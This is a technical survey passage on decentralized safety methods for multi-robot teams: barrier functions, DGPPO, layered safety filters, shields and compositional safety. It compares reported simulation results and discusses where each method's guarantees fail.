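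Robot i's copy of the joint function B, written B̂_i, contains the robot's own state, its estimates of the other robots' states and a correction term. The robot computes the estimates and the correction itself, so it can calculate their rates of change and check the barrier condition for B̂_i without knowing what the other robots will do next.

The correction keeps B̂_i slightly too pessimistic. Peng and colleagues prove that

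B < B̂_i < B + ρ(t),

where ρ(t) is a tolerance that shrinks over time to a fixed level. If even one controllable robot keeps its B̂_i at or below zero, the original constraint holds.

A simulation tested the method with four robots, one of them uncontrollable. Robots 1 and 2 had to stay within 1.25 of each other, and robot 3 had to stay within 1.25 of the uncontrollable robot. All three also had to avoid collisions with obstacles and other robots. Every B̂_i stayed on the safe side throughout. The tolerance fell from 1 to 0.15, but even 0.15 is large for these constraints. Because they use squared distances, an overstatement of that size raises the minimum distance between two robots from 0.20 to 0.44.

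The proof also assumes that the filter always has a solution. The definition of the barrier function requires only that some joint action, which includes the uncontrollable agent's action, satisfies the condition. If a pedestrian runs away faster than robot 3 can drive, robot 3 can't stay within 1.25, however good its estimates are.

### DGPPO's barrier function for teams of any size

DGPPO gives every agent the same decision rule and the same function B̃, which takes only the agent's local observation o_i. Whenever every agent has B̃(o_i) ≤ 0, the shared rule must lead to B̃(o_i⁺) ≤ (1 − a) B̃(o_i) for every agent, where o_i⁺ is its next observation. This resolves the coupling problem by assuming that every neighbour follows the same rule.

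The maximum of these values over the agents is a barrier function for the team. To prove this, let j be the agent with the largest value at the next step. That value is at most (1 − a) B̃(o_j), which is at most (1 − a) times the largest current value.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a function that meets the requirement for a specific number of agents, N, meets it for any larger team, if each agent's motion depends only on its own state and action. Agent i's next observation depends on agents slightly beyond its sensing radius R, and those agents act on what they sense within their own radius R, so only agents within about 2R of agent i can affect that observation. N is the largest number of agents that fit in this area, which is several hundred drones in their simulation. They trained with at most eight, so the theorem doesn't cover the trained function.

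Unlike *GCBF+*, this version doesn't need B̃ to change smoothly when a neighbour comes into view, because the condition compares only successive steps. The condition must still hold across the step in which the neighbour appears. Zhang and colleagues encourage this with a network that can learn to give distant neighbours no weight. V_i^h meets the requirement for B̃ if it depends only on o_i, but hidden drones can make it depend on more than that.

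### How DGPPO trains the policy

A safety filter needs a model to predict the next state, but DGPPO assumes the dynamics are unknown, so it applies the barrier condition during training and uses no filter at run time. This also avoids a weakness of filters, which check only one step ahead. In one simulation, a *GCBF+* drone stopped behind a large obstacle because stopping was the smallest safe change to its proposed action, while the DGPPO drone flew around the obstacle.

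Each round of training simulates the team twice. In one simulation the actions are partly random, so the policy can explore. In the other, each drone takes its most likely action, and the program learns V_i^h from the result, because the theorem applies to a deterministic policy. The program then measures how far each drone's action broke the condition:

C_i = V_i^h(o_i⁺) − (1 − a) V_i^h(o_i).

DGPPO requires the mean of max{0, C_i} to be zero. Negative values count as zero in this mean, so good outcomes can't cancel bad ones.

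For each recorded step, DGPPO's update lowers the task cost if the drone met the condition and lowers the violation if it didn't. The simplest alternative would be to lower the cost only when there are no violations anywhere, but then a single violation would stop all progress on the task.

Zhang and colleagues call this gradient projection. They prove that if the policy has separate parameters for each state, the two kinds of update are at right angles, so to first order neither undoes the other. A neural network shares its parameters between states, so the result holds only approximately. To compensate, they double the weight on safety halfway through training and again at three quarters.

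Each drone's update uses only its own C_i, so, as in Def-MARL, training may not discourage a drone from forcing a neighbour into a wall.

### DGPPO's results

The tests covered four navigation tasks with obstacles and three tasks with physical contact. In two of the contact tasks, drones push a box from the inside, and in the third they turn a heavy bar to a target angle. Most of the competing methods were the ones Def-MARL was compared with, which use fixed penalties or Lagrange multipliers. Another method used a penalty that grew during training.

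With three agents, DGPPO had the lowest cost among the methods whose safety rate was close to 100%. Unlike the other methods, it did not need different settings for different tasks. Its training took about 12 hours on one GPU, compared with 10 for fixed penalties and 14 for the Lagrangian method.

Further tests support several parts of the design:

- With a = 0, the drones could never give up any margin, and the cost was high. With a = 1.2, the policy was unsafe. Values between 0 and 1 gave similar results.
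- Learning V_i^h from partly random flights worsened both cost and safety.
- On one of the box tasks, using h_i in place of V_i^h lowered the safety rate by about 15%.
- On the same task, requiring only the mean of C_i to be zero or below produced an unsafe policy. Choosing between cost and safety for the whole batch, rather than for each step, kept the policy safe but made the cost much higher.

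Zhang and colleagues also trained DGPPO with eight drones on TARGET and tested it on larger teams at the same density. The table sets the safety rates beside those of Def-MARL with separate budgets:

| Drones | DGPPO | Def-MARL |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| 128 | 98.2% | 99.6% |
| 512 | 98.5% | 99.5% |

With 512 drones, an average of 7.7 per run were unsafe under DGPPO and 2.6 under Def-MARL. These figures aren't directly comparable, because DGPPO's drones could fly up to ten times as fast. Zhang and colleagues warn that DGPPO can't be used at a much higher density than in training.

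### When the pairwise checks conflict

A filter with one condition per neighbour may have no solution even when it can satisfy each one separately. This happens in leaking corners, such as the state in the previous section where drone B is trapped between A and C in a tube.

Choi and colleagues simulated three air taxis, which turn slowly and can't stop in mid-air. Any two of the three aircraft could have stayed apart if the third had not been there. Although all three tried to avoid each other, they came closer than the minimum allowed distance.

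The theorem about constraint-value functions shows that functions V_i^h describing one joint policy can't conflict when all are zero or below, because that policy's action satisfies all of them. Choi and colleagues' pairwise functions can conflict because each is based on the best policy for its own pair. However, a computer can calculate a pairwise function accurately on a grid, which took less than an hour for the air taxis. The functions V_i^h for a whole team have to be learned, and errors in them can reintroduce conflicts.

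Choi and colleagues give a condition under which agent i can avoid every neighbour:

1. Agent i and each neighbour could stay apart if the two cooperated.
2. At most one neighbour is so close that agent i needs its cooperation. All the others can keep clear whatever agent i does.

Agent i can then concentrate on the one close neighbour. But this guarantee covers only collisions that involve agent i, so two of its neighbours may still collide with each other. Choi and colleagues describe the general problem as open.

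### Layered safety

Their method therefore trains the agents to avoid such situations and uses a filter for what remains. It has three layers:

1. A learned policy proposes an action. In training, an agent pays a penalty if more than one other agent is within a "conflict range" and getting closer. A single close neighbour costs nothing.
2. The agent picks the neighbour with the most dangerous pairwise value.
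3. A filter changes the proposed action to satisfy the barrier condition for that neighbour.

The filter handles one neighbour at a time, so its conditions can't conflict, but its correction may push the agent towards another agent. The learned policy has to make this rare. The filter is off during the first half of training so that the agents can explore freely. The program then switches it on and gradually raises the required distance from zero.

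The conflict range should be the distance beyond which an agent can avoid even a hostile neighbour. For small drones that must stay 0.5 metres apart, Choi and colleagues use a range of 1.0 metre, which is too short given the drones' stated speed limit of 1 metre per second and acceleration limit of 0.5 metres per second squared. Two drones approaching head-on at full speed from 1.0 metre apart would come within 0.2 metres of each other even if both braked and swerved as hard as they could. The range therefore works as a training signal but doesn't guarantee that the drones stay far enough apart.

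In simulation, Choi and colleagues compared their method with DGPPO and with a filter based on a hand-designed barrier function. They trained the learned policies with four drones, then tested them with four drones in a larger area and with eight that had to cross from one line to another. A near-collision is a recorded time step in which two drones are less than 0.5 metres apart:

| Method | Goals reached, 4 drones | Near-collisions, 4 drones | Goals reached, 8 drones | Near-collisions, 8 drones |
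|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered method | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DGPPO | 96% | 0.04% | 100% | 9.1% |
| Hand-designed barrier function | 100% | 0% | 93% | 8.8% |

The layered method has a model of the drones' dynamics, which DGPPO lacks. DGPPO may also have had too little training. Choi and colleagues gave both learning methods 10 million simulation steps, whereas the settings in the DGPPO paper suggest more than 3 billion (200,000 updates with 128 simulations of 128 steps each).

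In another test, with six drones, a policy trained without any safety measures had more than one neighbour within the conflict range 21.9% of the time. Training with the filter and the gradual increase in distance reduced this to 16.9%, and adding the penalty reduced it to 15.1%. The filter prevented collisions in all three cases, so the better policies mainly saved time.

In flights with real drones, three Crazyflies had to pass through two shared waypoints before landing. They finished in 12.95 seconds with the layered method and 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. The second policy took longer because the filter kept one drone away from the others at the first waypoint, and that drone had to come back for a second pass. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, and one laptop ran a separate policy for each drone.

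The simulated air taxis had a harder task. The table compares the layered method with versions that leave out the penalty or all safety training:

| Training | Merging: travel time | Merging: near-collisions | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered method | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |
| No penalty | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| No safety training | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |

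Eight aircraft merged into one route in the first scenario, and 16 flew along two crossing routes in the second. The layered method was much faster in both scenarios, but near-collisions still occurred in both. In the crossing scenario, it was barely safer than using no safety training.

### Shields for finite systems

If a team has a finite number of states and actions, a computer can in principle list every joint action after which the team can stay safe forever. A shield is a component that blocks all other joint actions. Because it considers the whole team at once, it always leaves at least one joint action available in a safe state, so conflicts between pairs of agents can't rule out every option.

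*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Daniel Melcer, Christopher Amato and Stavros Tripakis, 2022) shows how to split a central shield into one shield per agent. Each agent gets its own list of permitted actions, and every combination of actions from these lists must be safe, so the agents can choose without communicating. In several tasks, they did about as well as agents with a central shield.

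Independent checks rule out some safe combinations of actions, as they did for the shared power budget, where separate checks covered only a rectangle inside the triangle of safe draws. Suppose two drones are at opposite ends of a corridor and each can enter or wait. Every combination is safe except both entering. The two lists of allowed actions therefore cannot both contain "enter", so one drone's list must contain only "wait". This fixes the priority in advance, and that drone must wait even when the other is not going to enter.

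The larger problem is that the number of joint states and actions grows exponentially. Choi and colleagues name this growth as the obstacle to designing shields for teams.

### A compositional theorem for continuous motion

Guo and colleagues avoid listing the joint states. For agents that move continuously, their "compositional safety" theorem derives the team's safety from separate controllers. Each controller turns every constraint h_ij ≤ 0 into an equation, h_ij + μ_ij = 0, where μ_ij ≥ 0 is the remaining margin. It then picks an action that keeps all its equations true, so its constraints continue to hold. The controller treats the neighbours' motion as a known disturbance in these equations and cancels it.

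The controller uses a direct formula, whereas a filter would have to solve an optimisation problem. Guo and colleagues report that training took 8 to 10 hours, compared with more than five days for a version with a barrier-function filter. A learned policy above the controllers sets short-term goals. In the SPREAD task, a simple goal-seeking rule with the safe controllers kept 97.6% of agents safe, but only 49% were both safe and successful. With the learned policy, these figures rose to 99.8% and 87%.

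The theorem relies on two conditions that can fail in a tight encounter. First, an agent must be able to influence all its constraints independently. Drone B in the tube can't do this when it has no margin left on either side, because any move away from A brings it closer to C. Second, the agent must know how its neighbours are moving. The required distance in Guo and colleagues' method depends on closing speed, so its rate of change depends on the neighbours' accelerations. Two drones that react to each other would each need to know the other's acceleration before choosing their own.
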